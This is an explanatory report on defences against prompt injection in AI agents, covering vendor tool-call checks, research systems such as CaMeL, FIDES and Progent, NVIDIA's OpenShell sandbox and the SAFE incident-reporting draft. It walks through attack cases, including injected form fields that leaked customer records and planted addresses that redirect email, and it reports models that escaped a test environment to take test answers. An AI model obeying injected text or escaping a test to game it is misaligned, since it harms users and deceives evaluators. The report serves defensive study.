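Zenity, which specialises in securing AI agents, connects in the same way. Its setup guide lists the data Zenity receives, including earlier tool outputs and the agent's reasoning, and gives separate addresses for Europe and the United States. The guide covers Microsoft's settings except the one for late answers, so a customer who follows it exactly will keep the default, which lets a tool call run when Zenity's answer is late.

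Zenity probably doesn't use its most sophisticated analysis to decide whether a call runs. According to Zenity's *AI Detection & Response*, which describes the company's wider product, language models find reworded attacks and actions that depart from the user's request. These detections run asynchronously so that users don't have to wait, which means they can alert a security team after an email has been sent but can't stop it. Zenity also describes a much simpler rule that flags any recipient whose domain is not on the customer's list. This rule would at least raise an alert about the address in Microsoft's BCC example, regardless of the surrounding text.

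### Checks inside the application or at a gateway

Developers who build agents without a platform like Copilot Studio can put the check in their own program. Cisco offers an open-source software kit that does this with one added line of code. The kit modifies the program's existing libraries at runtime to route language model calls through Cisco's inspection service, along with calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

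Cisco's kit inspects both tool calls and their outputs. It can stop a poisoned output before the agent reads it, whereas Copilot Studio's check receives that output only when the agent proposes its next call. Developers can set the kit to block or only to log, and a blocked call produces an error that the program has to handle.

The kit covers only the libraries that Cisco has adapted. If a developer writes an email tool as an ordinary function without MCP, the kit can inspect the model's instruction to use the tool but not the outgoing email. Because the kit runs inside the application, an agent that can run code might start a separate program without the protection. Cisco gives no detection rates in its announcement and does not explain what happens when the inspection service does not respond.

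A gateway can check tool calls in one place instead of in each application. In June, Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Agentic AI Frontier* (2026) announced a plan to connect Prisma AIRS to Unity AI Gateway, which customers of the data company Databricks can use to route their agents' traffic to models and tools. The gateway would send prompts, responses and MCP calls to Prisma AIRS for checking. Prisma AIRS could also remove sensitive data and let the rest continue, which Copilot Studio's interface does not allow. One set of rules would cover every application that uses the gateway, but not tool calls that an agent sends by another route.

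| Arrangement | What the checker receives | When the checker gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio with Defender, Prisma AIRS or Zenity | Each proposed tool call, with context | Call runs by default; administrators can choose to block |
| Cisco's kit inside the application | Model and MCP calls, and their results | Not covered in Cisco's announcement |
| Databricks gateway with Prisma AIRS (planned) | Prompts, responses and MCP calls | Palo Alto recommends blocking |

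In its announcement, Palo Alto calls a "fail-closed" approach "foundational" for agents, meaning that a tool call is blocked when the check gives no answer. But its own product for Copilot Studio works through an interface that allows the call in that case unless the customer changes the setting. The Databricks announcement is written almost entirely in the future tense, so it is evidence of a plan rather than a working defence.

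By June 2026, Microsoft had extended Defender beyond Copilot Studio with a preview that inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses for agents registered with Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing a company's agents. That would let Defender catch some injections before they reach the agent, although what it can do still varies by platform.

### An unmeasured defence and a confirmed flaw

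None of the four security vendors reports a detection rate or a false-block rate for these checks, and there appears to be no independent test of them. Tenable (2025), a security company, built its own Copilot Studio agent and showed that a simple injection could make it leak sensitive data, but did not measure how well a tool-call check would have protected it. A useful test would run the same tasks with the check on and off, let the attacker revise the injections, and record successful attacks, finished tasks and late answers.

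The best-documented flaw in Copilot Studio shows why warnings and blocks need to be measured separately, though it doesn't fill this gap. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-21520, confirms that an attacker without an account could obtain sensitive information over the network. Microsoft supplied the description, classed the flaw as command injection and rated it 7.5 out of 10. The record, published on 22 January, doesn't mention prompt injection or explain how the attack worked.

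STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) credits Capsule Security with discovering the flaw, and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports Capsule's account of the attack. An attacker typed instructions into an ordinary SharePoint form field, such as the comments box. When the agent processed the form, it treated the text as its own instructions, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data was still sent.

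CSO Online does not identify those mechanisms, so the incident is not evidence that Defender's tool-call check failed. The check may never have been connected. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its own servers, and STAR Labs lists no known exploitation.

Capsule also found a similar attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. As in ForcedLeak, the instructions arrived in a public lead form, but the agent sent the customer records by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not control. Salesforce called the leak "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers can require human approval. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Capsule's recommendations include giving agents fewer permissions and strictly controlling outbound email, neither of which depends on recognising the injection.

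## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Several research systems use an external policy to restrict every action an agent takes. Their designers assume that some injections will fool the model, and they aim to limit the harm. Three of the best known are CaMeL from Google DeepMind, FIDES from Microsoft and Progent from researchers at three universities.

A security product connected to Copilot Studio checks whether a tool call looks suspicious. CaMeL and FIDES instead decide whether to allow a call based on where its data came from, and Progent decides based on whether the user's task needs the call.

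### CaMeL

CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model processes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text, which the privileged model never receives. When the quarantined model extracts something from that text, the privileged model gets only a reference to the result, which lets it pass the result on without processing its contents.

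Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that DeepMind's researchers found in this design. An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can still change a value the plan uses. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to send the October accounts to a new auditor, whose email address is in the engagement letter. An attacker has added text to the letter that gives his own address as the auditor's. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

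1. The privileged model, which has only the bookkeeper's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the letter, extracts the address, opens the accounts and emails them to that address.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the letter and records that its contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns the attacker's address. The interpreter records that this address came from the letter, so it is untrusted too.
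4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the recipient against a policy. The address is untrusted and does not appear on the list of known contacts, so CaMeL asks the bookkeeper to approve it.

With the 2023 design alone, the last step would have sent the accounts to the attacker. CaMeL's policy checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct, so the bookkeeper would see the same question even if the letter were genuine. The bookkeeper still has to notice that the address is wrong.

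An injection that tells the assistant to forward the payroll as well would fail much earlier, because the program has no such step. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) counted how often the lack of a step is enough to stop an attack, using the 144 pairs of user task and attack from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan written from the user's request. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step that the attacker could redirect, as in the auditor example.

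When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With the checks off, a few attacks succeeded. Two of them occurred in a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file named, so keeping the file away from the model did not stop the attacks.

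They also found two ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a secret determines what the program writes to it. But if the secret causes the program not to write to the variable, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. The other leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop. Whether the policy blocked a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. Both leaks require an oddly structured program, which an attacker who cannot influence the plan would probably struggle to obtain.

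### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dora another, the readers of a summary of both are

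{Ann, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dora} = {Ben, Carl}.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential call, such as a payment, may run only if it results from trusted data. A call that sends information may run only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

These rules are very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, its whole conversation is untrusted and it can no longer make payments. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool output in a variable outside the conversation. The agent can copy three emails into a Slack message by naming the variable, without reading them. A policy can also require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

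Some tasks depend on what the hidden text says. If a user asks the agent to look for a meeting request in her email and add the meeting to her calendar, FIDES has an isolated model read the emails and give the agent only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An attacker who wrote the email can still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no cannot carry an instruction to send money. Costa and colleagues left this restricted answer out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

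With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules. None succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES with the rules on, once the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that their policies deliberately allowed. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent finished when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
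| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks in every area except travel. The rules permit many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text helped little. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks.

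Labels can also reduce how often an agent needs human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked labels asked for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent that did not, and finished the same share of tasks.

### Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks its tool calls against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, usually with conditions on the inputs. For example, a rule may allow Slack messages only to one named person. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent then receives an error message and can carry on with its task.

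Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since that model may read an injection, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

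A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a colleague's email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. Letting the agent read the messages and use Slack expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict the Slack rule to that name without approval. If text in one of the messages then leads the model to propose a rule for emailing a stranger, the solver detects another expansion.

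On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In that test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote rules for these attacks rather than how strong the guarantee is. Without updates, the first policy reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to read.

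### The June 2026 comparison

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare these three systems with four similar ones and relate the systems to three ideas from 1970s computer security. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

- Biba's integrity model says that a program that has read less trustworthy data may no longer change more trustworthy data. FIDES's rule for consequential calls is close to this, and CaMeL applies a similar restriction to individual values.
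- A reference monitor is a component that checks every access. Nobody should be able to bypass or alter it, and it should be small enough to verify. All three systems put such a check in front of the agent's tools.
- Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, which is Progent's aim.

The old requirements that a monitor be impossible to bypass and simple enough to verify help locate the weak points in CaMeL and Progent. Data that leaks through CaMeL's retry loop has bypassed the monitor. Progent's check is simple enough to verify, but it enforces rules written by a language model, which is too complex to verify.

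None of these systems protects the text an agent produces, so a poisoned document can still lead to a false summary that a person may act on. Labels also have to be right from the start. If a user pastes an attacker's text into her request, the system will treat it as trusted, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabeled data as trusted. Progent checks the inputs of a call but not where they came from, so it might allow a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email.

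The main caveat is that developers tested these systems mostly on fixed attacks, the method that had made many classifiers and trained models look secure. Progent's developers also attacked the model that updates its rules and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. But there was still no standard, independent test in which attackers who know the policy try to reach their goals through calls it allows.

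Narisetty and colleagues made a start by attacking Progent on part of AgentDojo. They wrote an injection that presents the harmful action as a necessary step the user has already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, as both agent and rule-writer. Standard attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the new attack succeeded in 2.6%.

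This is weak evidence of robustness. The researchers used a single handwritten template and did not search for a better one. They suspect that its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey. A third of the average comes from the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without Progent. Testing with attacks that are generated and revised has begun, in a 2026 benchmark called *AutoDojo* that also includes CaMeL and Progent.

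Results on AgentDojo may not carry over to agents that work through a command line, either. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to such agents, but neither clearly reduced the attack success rate. With the adapted Progent, the rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. A likely difficulty is that rules about named tools restrict little when one tool can run almost any program.

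### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

These defences block some legitimate tasks because those tasks often need the same kinds of action as attacks. How much legitimate work they block depends heavily on the test.

| Defence | Test | Finished without defence | Finished with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, under attack, o3 | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, no attack, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |
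| FIDES | AgentDojo, no attack, GPT-4o, mean of four workplaces | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo, under attack, Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 27% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, no attack, GPT-4o | 53% | 7% |

CaMeL's average loss is seven percentage points, but the loss varies widely between tasks. In the rerun by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL finished only 37.5% of the banking tasks with its checks on, about half as many as with them off. Costa and colleagues' classification helps explain this. In 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

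*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every task includes steps that the agent can't plan in advance. For example, an agent may reach a checkout page that requires a login, and then have to fetch a code from an email. CaMeL relies on a program written before the agent has seen the page, so the program has no step for this, and CaMeL finished no tasks with any of the four models tested. Progent can change its rules during a task and finished between 3% and 25% of tasks, depending on the model. With more tools to choose from, its rule-writer often set the wrong permissions, and over a long task these mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful action.

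Li and colleagues told the agents to work without asking for confirmation, so a user willing to answer an agent's questions might get more done. They also designed the tasks to be hard for fixed plans. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, toward tasks that fixed plans can handle. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

These defenses also require considerably more computation. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and in Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

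### When the user asks the agent to act on what it reads

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent, "Pay the bill in this file." The account number has to come from the file, so a rule against using untrusted account numbers makes the task impossible. Without that rule, anyone who can change the file can redirect the payment.

Garby and colleagues tried a compromise in their own agent, Randori. Its plan can specify, before Randori reads the file, that a particular untrusted value is acceptable for a particular action, so the file cannot influence which values are accepted. Randori finished about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

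In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to accept untrusted values, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. CaMeL's developers had found the same case in their own tests and classed it as outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The agent did what its user asked, and only someone who knew what the bill should have contained could have noticed the attack.

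The usual safeguard is to ask the user for confirmation. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, applies this safeguard strictly. Before it reads any tool output, it fixes the list of actions that change anything. Ordinary code then requires sensitive inputs, such as a recipient, to match a value in the user's request exactly. If the recipient appears only in a tool's output, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

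The attacker then has to deceive a person. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who have to approve many actions stop reading them, and they consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for these defences. Even cautious people can be deceived. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A confirmation helps most when the user can compare the proposed action with something else, such as an earlier invoice from the same supplier.

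### Limits in ChatGPT

In its design advice of March 2026, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support employee. Customers sometimes lie to such employees about missing refunds, so companies use software that caps the refunds an employee can give and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a person in the agent's position would work under.

OpenAI finds where controls are needed by looking for a source and a sink. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as following a link or sending a message. An attack needs both, so a developer can often restrict the sink without blocking the source.

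ChatGPT has such a guard, called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, most attacks on ChatGPT are attempts to send private information from a conversation to an outsider, and most fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, Safe Url is meant to detect that a web request would send out information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for permission, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

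This could stop a leak through an image's web address, like ForcedLeak's, but not an attack that sends nothing out, such as one that deletes files. OpenAI gives no figures in its advice for how many leaks Safe Url catches or how often it interrupts harmless browsing.

### OpenShell

Coding agents need broader limits because they can install software and write new programs as they work. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced OpenShell, an open-source runtime that puts each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the rest of the computer. NVIDIA says agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run inside it without changes to their code.

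OpenShell enforces its rules in a separate process that the agent can't reach, so an injection that persuades the agent to ignore its instructions doesn't change what the sandbox permits. OpenShell denies access by default, and a policy engine controls files, network connections and running programs. For example, the engine can let an agent install a verified add-on but stop it from running an unreviewed program. A privacy router keeps sensitive material with models on the user's own machine and sends requests to outside models only when the policy allows.

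When OpenShell blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change to the policy, but a person has to approve it. As with Progent, a deceived agent may make a convincing case for a permission it should not have. OpenShell logs everything it allows or denies, which would at least help an investigator afterwards.

NVIDIA says it is working with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud, Microsoft Security and TrendAI to align how their products manage and enforce policies for agents. It does not say what each partner contributes or which partner products already work with OpenShell. NVIDIA called the runtime an early preview and published no attack success or task completion rates with the announcement.

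NVIDIA also states that a compromised agent cannot leak credentials or private data, but it acknowledges that data can leave the sandbox where the policy explicitly allows it. If the bookkeeper's assistant ran in OpenShell, the policy would have to let it reach the mail server to do its job. The policy engine can allow or block a connection based on the program making it, the destination, the method and the path. An email's recipient is normally specified inside the message, so these rules could allow the connection even if the invoices were going to the wrong person. Preventing that would also require a check on the recipient, like the one in CaMeL.

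## Shared tools and incident reporting across companies

OpenShell is one of many tools that companies have contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July 2026. Companies can already use many of these tools. The alliance has also drafted a procedure for reporting incidents involving AI agents, but it does not appear to be in use yet. Two older groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, mostly publish guidance.

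### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the aim as an "open defense stack for agents", meaning layers of software that any company can inspect, change and run itself. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes layers that include the model, the harness, rules and their enforcement, recovery after an attack, and the underlying hardware. The enforcement layer is meant to allow, block or narrow an action, while Copilot Studio's interface cannot narrow one.

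SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the launch came six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models did this during a test of their hacking skills, not because of a prompt injection. When Hugging Face investigated, closed AI tools blocked its analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions.

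NVIDIA cites this as a reason defenders need open models. It is a fair example, but NVIDIA also sells the chips that run such models, and in the same announcement it asks regulators to avoid blanket restrictions on them.

SiliconANGLE puts the number of founding members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance at roughly two dozen, while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* puts it at at least 35. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, Zenity and some model developers, such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join at launch, and Meta is not on NVIDIA's list of partners either. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members on 2 September, when NVIDIA handed the alliance over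 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

Their absence matters more for incident reports than for tools that surround a model, because these companies run some of the most widely used agents and investigate what goes wrong with them. OpenShell, one such tool, can already run Claude Code and Codex.

### Tools against injection, and other tools

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* has a long list of contributions. These have the most to do with injection or tool abuse:

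| Tool | Contributor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Garak | NVIDIA | Tests a model for injections, jailbreaks and data leaks before release |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red-teaming |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run as the software changes |
| Verified agent skills | NVIDIA | Supplies signed instruction sets for agents, scanned for injections and tool poisoning |
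| Cedar | Amazon | Expresses fixed rules about what an agent may do |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Restricts what an agent can reach |
| DefenseClaw | Cisco | Adds automated controls on top of OpenShell |
| ADR | Uber | Reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt to the outcome |
| Numbat | Perplexity | Detects, investigates and prevents agent activity on employees' computers |

Several of these tools could have helped the bookkeeper whose assistant forwarded her invoices. Her company could have used Cedar to restrict the assistant to emailing known contacts, provided the harness passed the recipient's address to the rule. Security staff could have used ADR to trace the outgoing message back to the supplier's email. The company's developers could then have used RAMPART to test whether later versions of the assistant resisted the same attack.

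These tools share the limits of earlier defences. The Cedar rule would also stop some legitimate emails, and a test built from a past incident is still a fixed test. The signature on a skill proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed skill can still be harmful if the scan missed something.

Uber runs ADR on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 computers and other devices. ADR first checks the sessions quickly, then investigates the most likely threats in more depth. The session and device counts show that the system works at scale, but they don't measure how many injections it catches.

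Other contributions deal with agents' identities. Okta is developing examples of how agents in OpenShell can connect securely to business applications, and Palo Alto Networks has supplied tools that help agents retrieve passwords safely. Such tools can keep impostors out, but an agent that has been deceived still has a valid identity. The bookkeeper's assistant, for example, would have passed every identity check while it forwarded the invoices.

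Much of the list concerns other security problems. Capital One, Visa, Cloudflare and Wiz contributed tools that use AI to find flaws in software. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format that stops a downloaded model from running hidden code, and Veeam's Kanister helps companies restore lost data. CrowdStrike is training an NVIDIA model to write search queries for security analysts. Mistral's open-weight safety classifier, Shieldstral, might belong in the table, but NVIDIA does not say whether it detects prompt injections.

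Some of this software is older than the alliance. OpenShell, for example, came out in March. NVIDIA gives no attack success rates or task completion rates for the tools in the table. SiliconANGLE reports that Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, doubted that anyone could easily validate contributed open-source code, much of which depends on volunteers.

### How SAFE would handle an incident

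On 4 August, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. The steps below are as reported by Axios, in *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, and by Cybersecurity Dive.

1. **Who reports.** Members could be AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure or independent researchers. Government agencies could take part as observers without control.
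2. **What they report.** Members would report an AI system that accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses.
3. **What they keep.** Members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.
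4. **Whom they tell.** They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of data. A confidential report to SAFE would follow within four business days.
5. **What they publish.** Within 30 days they would publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow it. An update on the fix would be due within 90 days.
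6. **What SAFE does with the reports.** It would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend better ones. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), it could also publish reusable tests, detection rules, model configurations and policies in a form that software can apply directly.

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer is a member and discovers the leak on a Monday morning. If the deadlines run from discovery, the employer would have to tell the customers named in the invoices by Thursday morning and send SAFE its report by Friday. The supplier whose name the attacker used might also count as an affected organisation.

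The categories of reportable events cover agents that break out of tests better than agents deceived by prompt injection. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a company cannot excuse an incident on the grounds that its agent mistook the target for a simulation. Both rules would have covered the OpenAI incident. Many injections would also qualify, because they leak confidential information. But if an injection makes an agent pay a false invoice from its user's own account, the agent has not broken into anything or leaked confidential information, so the payment may not fit any of the three categories as Axios describes them.

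How widely SAFE defines near misses matters even more for prompt injection. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, a company that reports only successes leaves out 199 attempts that could show how attackers work. Reporting every attempt would overwhelm analysts, mostly with crude ones. A useful compromise might be to report attempts that got past one safeguard but failed at the next, such as an email that tricked the model into making a tool call that a later check blocked.

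SAFE has changed little publicly since August. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, which gave it a neutral host and suits the draft's principle that no single vendor should control the findings. At the time of the move, Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) described SAFE as an active project but still a proposed framework, and the alliance's website presented it as the current request for comments. By early December, there appeared to be no adopted version and no public sign of a first report.

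### The case for confidential sharing

A company that finds a conventional bug can issue a patch and give the flaw a public identifier, as Microsoft did for the leak in Copilot Studio. Agent failures often do not fit this system. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch and no signature to match. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

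Existing channels also work badly for anyone who finds a flaw that several models share. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, because even experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and each recipient asks for different information. Reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't speed up reporting it to the next. This matters for injection because an attack that works on one model can work on others, as the public competition showed. A company that discovered such an attack could warn many others before criminals found it.

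### What may keep companies from reporting

The draft uses NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. According to TinyFish's newsletter article *What the evidence list actually defines*, pilots send their reports to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and the pilot gets proof of filing, which can spare them the penalty for an unintentional violation.

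SAFE has no equivalent protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a customer who sues could demand the records a company preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects companies to respond to this risk, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to stay out or keep fewer records. However, the affected customers have a strong claim of their own, and a promise of immunity would weaken it.

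Explaining the proposal to Axios, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano compared the harness to a flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. In American aviation, NASA's reporting system relies on people's own accounts of what went wrong, while a separate agency investigates accidents using the recorders and publishes its findings. SAFE would ask companies for a candid account, the harness's records and often a public report. Defenders would learn more about each incident, but companies would have more reasons not to take part.

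Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The record of an agent's steps can contain the developer's instructions, customers' messages and details of internal systems, and many SAFE members would be competitors. Removing those details protects the company but may remove what another defender needs. The most useful facts about an injection are the planted text and where the agent read it, and both may come from a confidential document.

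Joining SAFE is voluntary, and the draft creates no legal duty to report. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body or authority. By that definition, SAFE would be closer to information sharing, and its members would still have to meet any legal duties to notify regulators. Cybersecurity Dive has doubts about how widely the guidelines will be adopted without OpenAI and Anthropic. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but NVIDIA helped draft the proposal.

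Reports are also hard to combine when organisations record different things. The OECD article *When it comes to AI incidents* points out that the OECD's common reporting framework lacks information that security teams need. Unlike an accident, such as a camera misreading a shirt as a number plate, a prompt injection is the work of an attacker who may try again, so the report has to help others recognise the next attempt.

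*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on seven points, including enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report. SAFE's draft is most detailed on what happens after a report, but a company deciding whether to report will probably look first at enforcement and anonymity.

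### Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work with other companies on agent security through different groups, but all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which published its brief on agents in June 2026. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, enforced outside the model's reasoning.

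Its most concrete advice is based on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so one proposal for riskier uses is never to give an agent all three at once. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three. Her company could let it read email only from trusted senders, but that would keep out new suppliers. The company could also give it access to less of the mailbox, which might hide the invoices she needs, or let it write only to approved recipients, which would delay email to new customers.

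The third element of the trifecta, a way to communicate externally, can be hard to spot. In ForcedLeak, the agent sent the data out by displaying an image, which few people would list as a way to communicate. The trifecta concerns data theft, so removing one element does not necessarily prevent a payment or deletion triggered by an injected prompt.

The brief also covers false information planted in an agent's memory, which a check on incoming text can miss. Agents increasingly keep a memory between tasks, and an attacker can tamper with it. If the bookkeeper's assistant stored a false address for her auditor, it might send the accounts there months later, when the original email was gone. The Forum describes directories of vetted outside tools and suggests testing any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data. It also describes permissions that last for a single use and a "logged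 out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's passwords.

The Forum recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that oversight is only an illusion if users click through every request. Checking each output is impractical when many agents work in parallel, so people might instead supervise the whole workflow and step in only for consequential or uncertain actions. The Forum lists this approach as an open question, along with permissions that expire after each step and standard tests for agent security. Its brief contains no measurements of its own, so it is best read as a list of what developers consider sensible.

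The Coalition for Secure AI grew out of work that Google donated in 2024. According to AI Era's *CoSAI*, an unsigned reference page, its main sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, and Meta joined them in February 2026. Under its principles for agents, which are close to the Forum's advice, developers should keep people accountable for what an agent does, give it only the permissions its purpose requires, and record its actions so that others can verify them.

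The coalition has also published a paper on MCP security and a framework that covers the stages of responding to an AI incident. AI Era points out that the framework lacks forensic procedures and specific signs of a compromised AI system. Investigators would need these after an injection to find out which document carried it and whether other agents had read that document.

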